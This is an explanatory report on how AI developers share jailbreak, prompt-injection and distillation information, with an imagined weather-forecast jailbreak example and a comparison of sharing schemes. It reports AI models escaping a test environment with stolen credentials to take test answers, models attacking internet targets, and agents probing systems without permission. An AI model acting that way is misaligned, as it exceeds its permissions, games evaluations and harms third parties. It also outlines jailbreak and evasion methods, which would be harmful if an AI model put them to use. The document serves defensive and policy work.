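# Sharing Attack Methods Between AI Companies: Anonymised Data, Disclosure Risks and Credit for New Techniques

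## What is an attack pattern, and what does sharing one involve?

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help making weapons or breaking into computers. Many people try to get round these safeguards, some to cause harm and others to find the gaps before criminals do. An attack pattern is a description of how such an attack works, general enough for a reader to recognise other instances of it. The term comes from conventional computer security. MITRE's *CAPEC Glossary*, part of a public catalogue of attacks on software, defines it as the common approach and attributes involved in exploiting a weakness.

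Ways around one AI model's restrictions often work on other kinds of models too, according to a taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. NIST calls an attack "transferable" if it affects models other than the one on which it first worked. A company that learns of such an attack can warn its competitors, but the warning may also reach people who want to use the attack. This raises the questions of whether sharing helps defenders more than attackers, when and in how much detail someone should publish a method, and who gets the credit for devising it.

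### Three kinds of attack and one defence

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to refuse. The attacker is a user of the model and needs only the ordinary chat window. The survey *SoK* (2026) defines a jailbreak formally, starting with a harmful request, $P_{harm}$, that the model $M$ refuses. The attacker applies a transformation $T$ to produce a new prompt, $P_j = T(P_{harm})$, and sends that instead. The jailbreak has worked if the reply, $M(P_j)$, fulfils the original request. The reply is compared with $P_{harm}$ rather than $P_j* because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition. Another company would most want to know the method, $T$, rather than a single prompt it produced. Some methods work for only one request, but a universal jailbreak works for many different harmful requests, so the attacker doesn't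 need to find a new method each time.

In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may obey. The attacker is a third party, and the victim is often the model's user. Databases once had a similar flaw. They ran commands that attackers had typed into web forms, and programmers learned to fix this by keeping data and commands apart. A language model has no such separation. It receives one stream of text and predicts what comes next, so David C thinks a complete fix may never arrive. If so, a description of a prompt injection could stay useful to attackers long after defenders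 have read it, since no patch would make it obsolete.

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* covers the unauthorised kind, in which an outsider collects the answers covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms. (The Forum is a non-profit supported by six large developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) The copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Each prompt could look harmless on its own, but Anthropic recognised the campaigns by their volume, their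 repetitive structure and the coordination between accounts. Another company would therefore learn very little from a single prompt and more from indicators, which are specific traces of an attack such as an account or an internet address.

Safeguard classifiers are separate models that read what goes into a chatbot and what comes out, and block what looks dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it needed 23.7% more computing and made the model refuse harmless questions slightly more often. The next version, from January 2026, screens every exchange with a check that needs little computing because it uses the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Suspicious exchanges go to a stronger classifier that reads the question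 and answer together, because an answer can seem harmless without the question. This reduced the extra computing to about 1%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to break the system, and no attack got all eight test questions answered in as much detail as an undefended model would give. That test looks for universal jailbreaks, which work across many questions. Narrower attacks can still succeed, and the same testing found one high-risk vulnerability. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples, so a company that hears of a new attack can, in principle, write examples of it and train its classifier to catch them.

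### One jailbreak at five levels of detail

How much a description helps attackers or defenders depends on how much of the attack it contains. Suppose a chatbot refuses to explain how to open a certain lock, but a tester finds that it will explain if the request is written as a weather forecast. The tester could write this up in five ways.

| Level of detail | In the imaginary case | What a defender can do with it | What an attacker can do with it |
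|---|---|---|---|
| Exact prompt | The full text that got the lock explained | Search old conversations for the same text and find the accounts that sent it; try it on other models | Paste it in and get the same answer, with no skill |
| Reusable template | The same text with a blank where the request goes | Fill the blank with many requests to see how far the attack reaches | Fill the blank with a request of their own |
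| Technique | "Forbidden requests get through as weather forecasts" | Write many variants and train a classifier on them | Write a version and keep trying until one works |
| General class of weakness | "Safety training did not cover unusual formats" | Look for the same gap in their own training | Learn roughly where to search, and still have to find a method |
| Bare statistic | "60 of 500 attempts succeeded" | Track the rate over time and decide how much to spend on defence | Learn that the model is worth attacking |

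The exact prompt is useful to a defender mainly for searching records of past use. It makes a weak filter, and David C warns against blocking known phrases because there are endless ways to reword an attack. MLCommons, an industry group that develops tests for AI systems, met the same problem when it set out to classify jailbreaks, since each mechanism can take many forms. Attackers have an easier job, as they can use the prompt unchanged until somebody fixes the vulnerability.

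Further down the table, the attacker has more work left to do. Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks has separate scores for how easily an attacker could obtain a technique and how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack. An attacker who receives the template has to do neither. A one-sentence account of the technique spares the attacker most of the search, which may be the larger part of the work if the technique took a specialist months to find, but the attacker still has to write a version and test it. Knowing only the general weakness saves much less work. On this reasoning, sharing the technique looks worthwhile for defenders, who have staff and test systems ready to turn one sentence into hundreds of examples. A patient and skilled attacker could do the same, though, and we would need evidence to know how many attackers are patient and skilled.

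In conventional security, MITRE sorts attack patterns into three similar levels. Its "meta" patterns describe an approach without tying it to any technology, its "standard" patterns describe one technique, and its "detailed" patterns set out a complete sequence of steps against a specific technology. These correspond roughly to the class of weakness, the technique and the template. The exact prompt is closer to what MITRE calls an exploit, an input designed to take advantage of a weakness, and the statistic describes no method. A company that speaks of sharing attack patterns could therefore mean any of the three middle rows of the table, and a claim that such sharing is safe or useful means little until we know which row it refers to.

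Anonymising removes whatever identifies the contributing company, its users or the person who reported the attack. This protects the contributor, but it can leave the attack itself intact, and a template with every name removed is as dangerous as before. Cutting detail protects the public, because a bare statistic is nearly useless to an attacker. The statistic could still embarrass the company if its name were attached.

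### Who may receive a description

The narrowest audience for an attack method is the company whose model it defeats. Telling that company first, and publishing only after a fix or an agreed time, is called coordinated disclosure. A sharing circle is a wider but still limited group of organisations that receives information under agreed confidentiality rules. The Forum's members set one up by voluntary agreement in March 2025. Many developers also have voluntary channels to the US government, including its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to the Forum's executive director in testimony to a House subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). Publication reaches everyone, including attackers.

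Security teams have standard labels for most of these audiences. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has four. RED information is only for the individual recipients. AMBER information may be shared with people who need to know it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients, though a stricter variant excludes the clients. GREEN information may circulate within a community but not through public channels, and CLEAR information may be shared without limit. A finder could send the lock prompt to the affected company under the stricter AMBER, share the technique with a group of developers under GREEN, and publish the statistic under CLEAR.

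These labels limit how widely a text may be shared but do not hide its source. To protect the source, meetings can add the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Both arrangements rely on trust. Under FIRST's rules, the source must make sure that recipients understand the label, and the labels do not affect freedom-of-information laws. A company may therefore give a government agency a description in confidence without knowing whether the agency could later have to release it. Meserole asked for clearer guidance on this point.

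### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) separates them by timing, direction, purpose and the people involved. Information sharing is an ongoing exchange, generally ahead of any particular event, in which all parties give and receive information to learn and prevent harm. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority that a qualifying event has happened. It usually runs one way, within a set time, and most often because a law or an order requires it. In incident response, mostly the affected company's own staff contain an incident and recover from it in real time.

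If the tester's employer tells other developers about the weather-forecast trick before anyone has misused it, that is sharing. If burglars then use the trick on a large scale, and the law counts this as a reportable incident, the company must report it to the authorities. Its engineers respond by closing the burglars' accounts and retraining the classifier. One attack pattern may therefore involve sharing, reporting and response, each with different obligations. The engineers need the exact prompt within the hour, whereas a regulator might need only a description of the harm and its extent.

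The Frontier Model Forum argues that mixing the three is harmful. It expects companies to say less in a sharing circle if taking part could trigger a legal duty to report, and early warnings would be lost. It also wants near-misses and minor events to go through voluntary channels, so that they don't bury the serious reports. The incentive it describes is plausible, but the argument also suits the Forum, whose members are the companies that mandatory reporting would bind. The Forum itself plays no part in such reporting, as it told a NIST workshop that same month. Voluntary sharing also lets a company stay silent about an attack that would embarrass it, which a reporting duty is partly meant to prevent.

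### Credit and attacker attribution

Security writers use "attribution" for identifying who carried out an attack, while researchers elsewhere use it for naming the author of an idea. Here, "attacker attribution" has the first meaning, and "credit" means public recognition of the person, team or company that first devised or found a technique. To identify the attackers in the distillation case, Anthropic matched internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests, and in some cases other companies confirmed that they had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. It published a summary of this evidence but not the underlying records, so outsiders have to take much of the accusation on trust.

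In the imaginary case, the tester who thought of the weather forecast is the originator and the burglars are the attackers. An attacker can also be the originator, since criminals can invent techniques that honest researchers later find independently. Anonymising makes it harder to identify attackers, because companies need to compare the accounts and addresses that an anonymised description leaves out. Somebody also has to keep a record of the originator's name so that they can be credited when the description is shared without it.

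## Which sharing schemes exist, and what has passed through them?

By late 2026, a company that discovered an attack on its AI model could tell its main competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, submit the incident to MITRE's sharing scheme, or publish its own account. An alliance of technology companies had drafted another scheme, and the US government had opened one and planned a second. The schemes vary in what they cover. The Forum's members exchange jailbreaks, for example, while the government's new group handles flaws that AI models find in ordinary software.

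### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and its mandate included secure channels for sharing information about AI risks. Its staff began with material that members had already published. They briefed members on lessons from OpenAI's threat reports and several jailbreaks Anthropic had disclosed, and helped notify researchers at the other firms. Meanwhile, the members' experts and lawyers spent about a year working out what rivals could exchange and what legal protection they would need. All the members signed the resulting agreement in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

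The agreement covers three categories of information. Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, and members can share indicators of these attempts and information about suspected attackers. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The Forum limits all three to serious risks to national security and public safety. The weather-forecast trick from the previous section would probably not qualify if it only produced advice on opening locks, but it would if it also worked for nerve agents.

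Members also agreed on how they may use the information. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they may use it to improve their safeguards, attack detection, safety tests and incident response plans, and to make synthetic training data for closing a known safety gap. A company that receives a competitor's jailbreak could therefore train its own classifier on variants of it, but couldn't use what it learned about the competitor's model to build a better product. Outsiders can do little to check that members follow these rules, because the exchanges are confidential. The Forum's public accounts don't mention removing the contributor's name, and with only six companies involved, the others might guess it anyway.

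For most of the first year, the public knew almost nothing about how much members used the agreement. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of the non-profit's safety assessment of AI companies, called the details of implementation and use "unclear". The Frontier Model Forum gave a partial answer in February 2026, when its *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in all three categories, including security vulnerabilities, "jailbreak repositories" and safety protocols. Some members have probably passed on working prompts or templates rather than general descriptions, since a repository is a collection and the Forum lists "artifacts related to jailbreaks" among the things members may share.

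Members also used the shared information to write guidance on dual-use prompts (questions about biology or computer security that could have a harmless or harmful purpose) and to build datasets for testing how models answer them. This is the most specific result the Forum has described. Its May 2026 brief refers to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no example of a company that blocked an attack because another had warned it. Neither document gives the number of jailbreaks shared or the time between a discovery and a warning.

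The Forum has a good reason to keep the methods secret, but that reason doesn't apply to the figures. The public evidence shows that members use the agreement, but not whether it makes their models harder to attack.

In February the Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models, and in May it was still working on this. An attack that works on the members' models may also work on those of xAI or Mistral, neither of which belongs to the Forum. Independent researchers are not part of the sharing either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes how reporting a flaw to one developer does not make it any faster to report it to another, a problem that its tool FLARE-AI is meant to reduce.

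### Does sharing against distillation serve safety?

In April 2026, the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, a use that the Forum's own accounts of the agreement don't mention. The article relied mainly on people familiar with the matter. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

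This kind of sharing is useful because a distillation campaign can be spread over several companies. On 8 September 2026, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency and the FBI published a joint warning about such campaigns, naming six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*, the agencies found that these companies had extracted billions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. The six spread their requests across model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators, which resell access to many models, so each provider sees only part of the traffic. By comparing indicators, providers can recognise a campaign that would look like ordinary business to any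 one of them.

The Forum includes too few companies for this task. The agencies listed xAI's Grok among the targets, along with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked for wider sharing that would include cloud platforms and aggregators. Even that might miss attackers who buy other people's conversations with a model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that this is much harder to catch than direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop. Buyers don't need an account with the developer, so there may be no suspicious account to share information about.

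The companies' motives are partly commercial. American developers worry that cheap imitations will take their customers. One person familiar with the findings told the Hindustan Times that US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the developers billions of dollars a year in profit. On safety, the companies argue that a copy without the original's safeguards could help someone make a pathogen. The agreement arguably allows for both motives. Fraudulent accounts could count as unauthorised access, which falls under "threats", and members may profile attackers, but only for safety and security.

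The safety argument depends on how much copying contributes to the dangerous abilities of the resulting models. When the sharing became public, the three companies had not provided evidence of how much Chinese developers' progress relied on distillation. The agencies went further in their September warning, concluding that distillation was a core part of several companies' strategy and had helped them close the gap with American models. That supports the claim that copying is effective, but it is little evidence of danger to the public. According to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*, China's commerce ministry denied the accusations and countered that the US had "extensively distilled Chinese models".

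Blocking a fraudulent account helps the company's profits and may also help the public, so commercial and public interests don't conflict here. They could conflict over jailbreaks, because a company that reports one admits that its safeguards failed, while a company that reports distillation presents itself as the victim of a theft. Members therefore have a stronger commercial reason to report distillation, and their cooperation on it is poor evidence that they will also be open about jailbreaks.

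Although the companies had a common commercial interest, their sharing remained limited because they were unsure what antitrust rules allowed them to exchange, people familiar with the effort told the Hindustan Times.

### MITRE's trade of incidents for access

MITRE, the non-profit behind the catalogue of attack patterns described earlier, runs AI Incident Sharing, a scheme with a much wider range of participants. It is part of ATLAS, MITRE's public knowledge base of methods for attacking AI systems. MITRE launched the scheme in October 2024 after working with more than 15 organisations (MITRE, 2024). Anyone can submit an incident through a public website. MITRE then considers the submitter's organisation for membership of a trusted community, whose members receive anonymised data about real attacks and accidents involving AI.

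MITRE offers access in return for a submission because companies often prefer reading other people's reports to writing their own. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* describes this as a direct exchange of information for membership, but in its announcement MITRE promises only to consider the organisation for membership. MITRE's Christina Liaghati told IT Brew that staff sanitise and anonymise the incidents so that companies need not fear for their reputations. The form has few required fields, to encourage submissions. This probably brings in more reports, but a short report may leave out details another defender would need to recognise the attack.

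The organisations that worked on MITRE's scheme included Citigroup, JPMorgan Chase, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, Verizon Business and several security firms. Microsoft was the only member of the Frontier Model Forum among them. Banks and hospitals mostly use AI systems that others have built, so they are more likely to see, and report to the scheme, a prompt injection against their customer-service software than a new universal jailbreak. MITRE's scheme and the Forum's therefore complement each other, so a developer that wants to know about attacks on its model in use may have to belong to both.

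Neither MITRE's announcement nor Sundar (2025), *Secure AI with Threat-Informed Defense*, gives a target for the number of incidents. In the latter, MITRE's research director planned to speed up the sharing and add more real-world observations to ATLAS. The three US agencies matched each stage of the distillation campaigns to ATLAS in their September 2026 warning, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns*. This shows that a common vocabulary for attacks is useful, but not how many companies have submitted incidents or whether anyone has stopped an attack with the data they received in return.

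### SAFE, a proposal with deadlines

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The models had used stolen credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take test answers from the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Six days later, Nvidia and about two dozen other organisations launched the Open Secure AI Alliance to develop and share security tools. Anthropic then reported that three of its models had attacked targets during tests that were connected to the internet because of a configuration error.

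On 4 August, the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The alliance had more than 120 members by then, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential system that would collect incidents and near misses, look for failures that recur across companies, and turn them into recommendations, tests and detection rules that anyone could use.

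SAFE mainly covers AI agents, which can act on computer systems as well as answer questions. Members would have to report an agent that broke into someone else's system, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that it had no permission. They would also report some near misses. These rules would apply even if the agent hadn't "meant" any harm or had believed that it was in a simulation. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* also lists the evidence that members would have to keep, including prompts, credentials, permissions and records of the agent's actions.

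The draft sets a deadline for each step:

| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Notify affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data | 72 hours |
| Send a first confidential report to SAFE | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary factual report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Provide an update on the repairs | 90 days |

Cybersecurity Dive notes that security, legal or investigative concerns could delay the public report. A company with something to hide could easily find such a reason for delay. Still, the report would let outsiders see at least some of the results, and neither the Forum's agreement nor MITRE's scheme is known to require anything similar from participants.

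These deadlines make SAFE more like incident reporting than the open-ended exchange that the Frontier Model Forum recommends. Members would join voluntarily but would then have to report specific events. The Forum's worry about legal exposure applies here, because SAFE does not formally protect a company from legal consequences if it reports something damaging. Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" from companies, but that may change when a member has to report a serious failure of its own.

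The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, in which pilots and others confidentially report mistakes and near misses to NASA. In CircleID's *SAFE for Whom?*, a pilot accepts the comparison but argues that the aviation system works because NASA is a public body that neither regulates airlines nor competes with them, and that SAFE has no equivalent. In SAFE, the participating organisations would build the system around themselves, and governments would be "non-controlling observers". The Linux Foundation answers that SAFE should have independent governance so that no company or part of the industry controls its findings. That may prevent one vendor from dominating, but it doesn't create an intermediary with nothing to gain or lose from the reports.

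SAFE was still a proposal in early September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's home page, *AI security has to be built in the open*, listed it as a current request for comments. The Linux Foundation took over the alliance from Nvidia that month, according to Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation*. At a conference in Prague in October, a questioner asked Nvidia's Mark Weatherford whether members would share with rivals. He said the alliance's success depended on its participants and acknowledged that some would always ask whether sharing was best for their company. He also pointed to hundreds of companies waiting for approval.

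However, the number of members is weak evidence when the most relevant companies are missing. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) names Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as non-members, and the incidents that prompted the alliance and its proposal happened at two of them.

So far, the alliance's members have mostly shared code. At a security conference in August, Microsoft contributed PyRIT, a toolkit for testing AI systems, and Nvidia contributed Garak, a program that scans language models for vulnerabilities. Uber contributed a system that reconstructs what an agent did and why, which it runs on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. Defenders can use these tools without knowing about anyone else's failures, so companies have little to lose by sharing them. These contributions are useful, but they don't show that the same companies will share information about their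 incidents.

### What the US government has built

In January 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) released a playbook for voluntarily sharing information about threats to AI systems among companies, federal agencies and foreign partners. That July, President Trump's AI Action Plan went further and called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, or AI-ISAC. Such centres already pass warnings between companies that run essential services such as water, finance and health care, but this would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. Companies could use it to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities in AI models, and to brief the government, which could then warn other businesses.

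Seven months later, the centre still existed only as a draft memo. Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters in February 2026 that the memo was "working its way through" and that he knew of no launch date. Nextgov reported in *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* that officials were still weighing several options for balancing government and industry leadership. They also wanted to avoid copying what private groups already did. Cybersecurity Dive reported a fear that industry would later set up a parallel group if the government got the design wrong. By August, the Open Secure AI Alliance had proposed its own exchange, so the delay may have helped cause the duplication that officials hoped to avoid.

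In September, the federal agencies were still urging AI companies to set up wider intelligence sharing among themselves, which suggests that the planned centre was not yet doing this for them. A private organisation, separate from the centre in the Action Plan, has also taken the name AI-ISAC. Its announcement, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), advertised a launch webinar for October 2025.

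The government moved faster on a different problem, the handling of flaws in ordinary software. Advanced models can now find more of these flaws than engineers can easily repair, and two companies may waste effort on the same one. On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a group meant to coordinate this work, which an executive order had required the month before. Its members include AI developers, open-source software projects, and banks, utilities and other providers of essential services. The White House calls it a clearinghouse, meaning a body that receives reports, assesses them and passes them to those affected. According to Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*, its stated purpose is to let participants share the vulnerabilities they find without duplicating work.

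Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI has found, checks that they are real and removes duplicates. Engineers from government and industry then decide which flaws are most urgent and work on repairs, a senior official explained in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). The group sends its findings to software makers through VINCE, Carnegie Mellon University's existing platform for coordinated disclosure. Participation is voluntary, and Gold Eagle can't order a company to repair anything. It doesn't replace the existing channels for reporting other software flaws or active attacks, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

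Gold Eagle's reports describe flaws in software, such as a bank's, rather than ways to get round the safeguards of the AI model that found them. A new jailbreak therefore has no obvious place in the scheme, even though AI developers take part. Gold Eagle shows that the government can build a clearinghouse within weeks when it decides to, and that a single body can check reports before passing them on.

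At the launch, the White House didn't name the participating companies. It also didn't say which agency would run the group from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). By September, Mondaq had identified the managers as the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, and had described the disclosure channel. The public accounts up to that point describe what Gold Eagle is supposed to do, but don't include how many flaws it has received or how many have been fixed.

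### The companies' own threat reports

Publication is the oldest of these channels. OpenAI has issued threat reports since 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several, including an account of a covert Iranian influence operation, an October 2024 update on influence and cyber operations, and two 2025 reports on malicious uses of OpenAI's models. Anthropic published its accusations about distillation in February 2026, and Google has written about a rise in attempts to extract its models' abilities. Anyone can read these reports, including developers outside the Forum, researchers, journalists and governments. Attackers can read them too, so the companies have reason to describe methods cautiously.

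Threat reports often concern misuse rather than attacks on safeguards. Someone who uses a chatbot to write political propaganda may never need a jailbreak, so other developers can learn from a report who ran the operation and why without learning about any weakness in their own models. Even when a report concerns an attack on a model, the company may withhold the evidence others would need to find the same attacker, as Anthropic did in its distillation report. Companies can share that evidence privately, as they seem to have done through the Forum.

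The companies also choose which cases to publish, so a reader can't tell how many similar cases a company left out or never noticed. Knowing how each company decides would help, but in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's assessors found no information on any framework at OpenAI for reporting serious incidents. A rise in published cases could mean more attacks, better detection or a greater willingness to publish. The reports are therefore good evidence that particular attacks happened, but they don't reliably show how common such attacks are.

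### How the schemes compare

Of these channels, only the companies' threat reports regularly describe individual cases. The Forum says in general terms that its members have shared information and benefited from it, but gives no figures. People use the attack descriptions in MITRE's public knowledge base, but that is not evidence about submissions to its sharing scheme. Gold Eagle has a working channel but no published results in the accounts above. SAFE and the AI-ISAC had not started, according to the latest accounts.

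| Scheme | Who takes part | What they share, and how | Main rules | Latest known state | Published evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six large AI developers | Jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities, in confidence | Voluntary; recipients may use it only for safety and security | In use since 2025; members planned to include other developers | Types of information shared, but no figures |
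| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Anyone may submit; accepted organisations receive data | Anonymised attacks and accidents | Submitters become candidates for access | Launched October 2024; expansion planned in 2025 | No submission figures in the launch announcement or 2025 plan |
| SAFE | Proposed for developers, users of AI, cloud providers and researchers | Incidents and near misses involving AI agents, first in confidence and then partly in public | Deadlines from 72 hours to 90 days; governments only observe | Request for comments in September 2026 | None yet |
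| AI-ISAC | Proposed for AI companies, infrastructure operators and government | Threats to AI systems and vulnerabilities in them | Undecided | Draft memo in February 2026, with no launch date | None yet |
| Gold Eagle | Federal agencies, AI developers, infrastructure operators and open-source projects | Software flaws that AI has found, after checks and removal of duplicates | Voluntary; no power to order repairs | Announced July 2026; disclosing flaws through VINCE by September | Description of the process, but no figures |
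| Companies' threat reports | Each company alone; anyone can read them | Selected cases of misuse and attack, in public | The company decides what to publish | Regular reports from OpenAI since 2024; others publish too | Individual cases, but no overall rate |

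## What do companies risk by sharing, and does anonymising protect them?

A company that reports an attack on its own model gives its competitors a record of a failure. It may also disclose what its customers wrote or create evidence for a later lawsuit. Removing names lowers some of these risks, but in a small sharing group the remaining details may still identify the sender. Each detail the company removes also makes the report less useful.

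### What a contributor can lose

Most evidence of an attack on a chatbot is text that somebody typed. A jailbreak prompt may come in the middle of a long conversation that also mentions an employer or an illness, and a prompt injection may arrive inside a customer's email. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) asks contributors to include the adversarial prompt and the part of the answer that shows the attack worked. A company that shares the conversation unedited risks breaking privacy law and its own promises to users. Federal guidelines provide for removing personal information that isn't directly related to the threat, according to the DHS inspector general's report *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025). With chatbots, personal information can be hard to separate from the threat. If a jailbreak works because the user poses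 as a named doctor at a real hospital, the name is both personal information and part of the attack. An invented name would usually work as well, but somebody has to test the altered prompt.

CISA's checklist also includes questions about which defences the attacker evaded and how the company detected the attack. Other defenders need this information, but it would also show an attacker what the company isn't monitoring, and a competitor could learn from it how the company built its safeguards.

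A company can be embarrassed even if every member is loyal, because the sharing scheme itself can leak. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) describes two early cases involving CERT, a government-sponsored centre that collected reports of security flaws. In January 2003, Next Generation Software Services accused CERT of passing the company's findings to third parties, including potential competitors, and later cut ties with the centre. In the other case, a hacker intercepted CERT's documents about a serious flaw in Sun Microsystems software and posted the details to a public mailing list.

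A written report also shows when a company knew about a weakness. If the weakness later contributes to somebody's injury, the victim's lawyers can ask why the company hadn't repaired it. This is awkward for prompt injection, because a complete fix may never arrive and the list of known weaknesses would only get longer. If a company shares a lawyer's analysis of an incident with outsiders, it can also lose legal privilege, the right to keep such advice out of court.

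Sharing also carries a risk under competition law, because rivals who exchange information about prices or plans may stop competing. Jailbreaks are very different from prices, but a conversation about attacks can move on to release dates, the cost of safeguards or which customers to refuse. Uncertainty about these rules has already limited what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google tell each other about distillation.

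Anonymising a report protects a company most against embarrassment. It also protects users' privacy if the company removes their details as well as its own. It does little to reduce liability, because a court can order the company to produce its own copy of the report. It does almost nothing to reduce antitrust risk, which comes from the exchange between competitors itself.

### Removing the details, field by field

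*Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes MITRE's incident format, which covers the affected AI artefacts (such as the model), the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the company detected the incident. Suppose burglars have used the weather-forecast trick on a home-security company's assistant. The table shows how the company might anonymise each field.

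| Field | Full record | Anonymised version | What the recipient can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected model | Name, version and date of the last update | "A large language model" | Judge whether its own model is similar enough to have the same weakness |
| Affected system | A home-security assistant with a filter from a named supplier | "A customer-service assistant" | Check whether it uses the same filter |
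| Affected users | 40 households in one city, with two conversations attached | "Households in Europe" | Connect the report with complaints from the same city |
| Attacker | Four accounts, their internet addresses and a payment card | "A small group working together" | Search its own records for the same people |
| Detection | The filter missed the answers, and a reviewer found them in a weekly sample | "Found in manual review" | Copy the check, or estimate how long the attack went unnoticed |

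None of these removals changes the weather-forecast technique, so the recipient can still train a classifier on it. Losing the details in the attacker row matters much more for distillation, where accounts and addresses are more useful than any single prompt.

Companies can sometimes compare such indicators without revealing them. Each company runs its addresses through the same one-way function, which turns each address into a scrambled code, and they look for matching codes. But the older and still common type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so a computer can scramble them all and find the address behind any code. Adding a secret key to the function prevents this only if nobody who wants to reverse the codes has the key.

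Another method is to publish only totals. Liaghati and Baker (2024), who worked on MITRE's scheme, describe dashboards that show trends across many incidents. Totals reveal little about any one incident, but they don't show a defender how an attack works. They can also expose a contributor's figures when very few companies contribute. If two companies report 50 incidents between them, each can subtract its own count to find the other's.

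The text of an attack can also identify the company that shared it, because a prompt may name the product and the model's answer may have a recognisable style. The company can leave out the answer, but then the recipient can't judge how much dangerous help the attacker received.

### Guessing the source in a circle of eight

Suppose eight firms share reports without names. A firm that receives a report can rule itself out, so a random guess at the sender has a one in seven chance of being right. If the report mentions that the attacked chatbot accepts spoken questions, and only two of the other seven firms offer that feature, the chance rises to one in two.

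Computer scientists measure this kind of protection with k-anonymity. A record is k-anonymous if its details fit at least *k* possible sources. In the example, one harmless-looking detail reduced *k* from seven to two. If the candidates are equally likely, the chance of a correct guess is $1/k$. A scheme could blur the details until at least, say, four firms fit, for instance by replacing "spoken questions" with "a feature other than text chat".

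Checking each detail separately isn't enough, because a combination of details can identify the sender. For example, if four of the seven firms accept spoken questions and three rent their computers from a particular cloud provider, but only one does both, then a report that includes both details reveals which firm sent it.

The value of *k* also depends on who is reading. An outsider starts with eight candidates. Two members who share information can rule themselves out, which leaves six. In a circle of six, such as the Frontier Model Forum's, a member starts with five, and a detail that excludes two of them leaves three, which is below a minimum of four.

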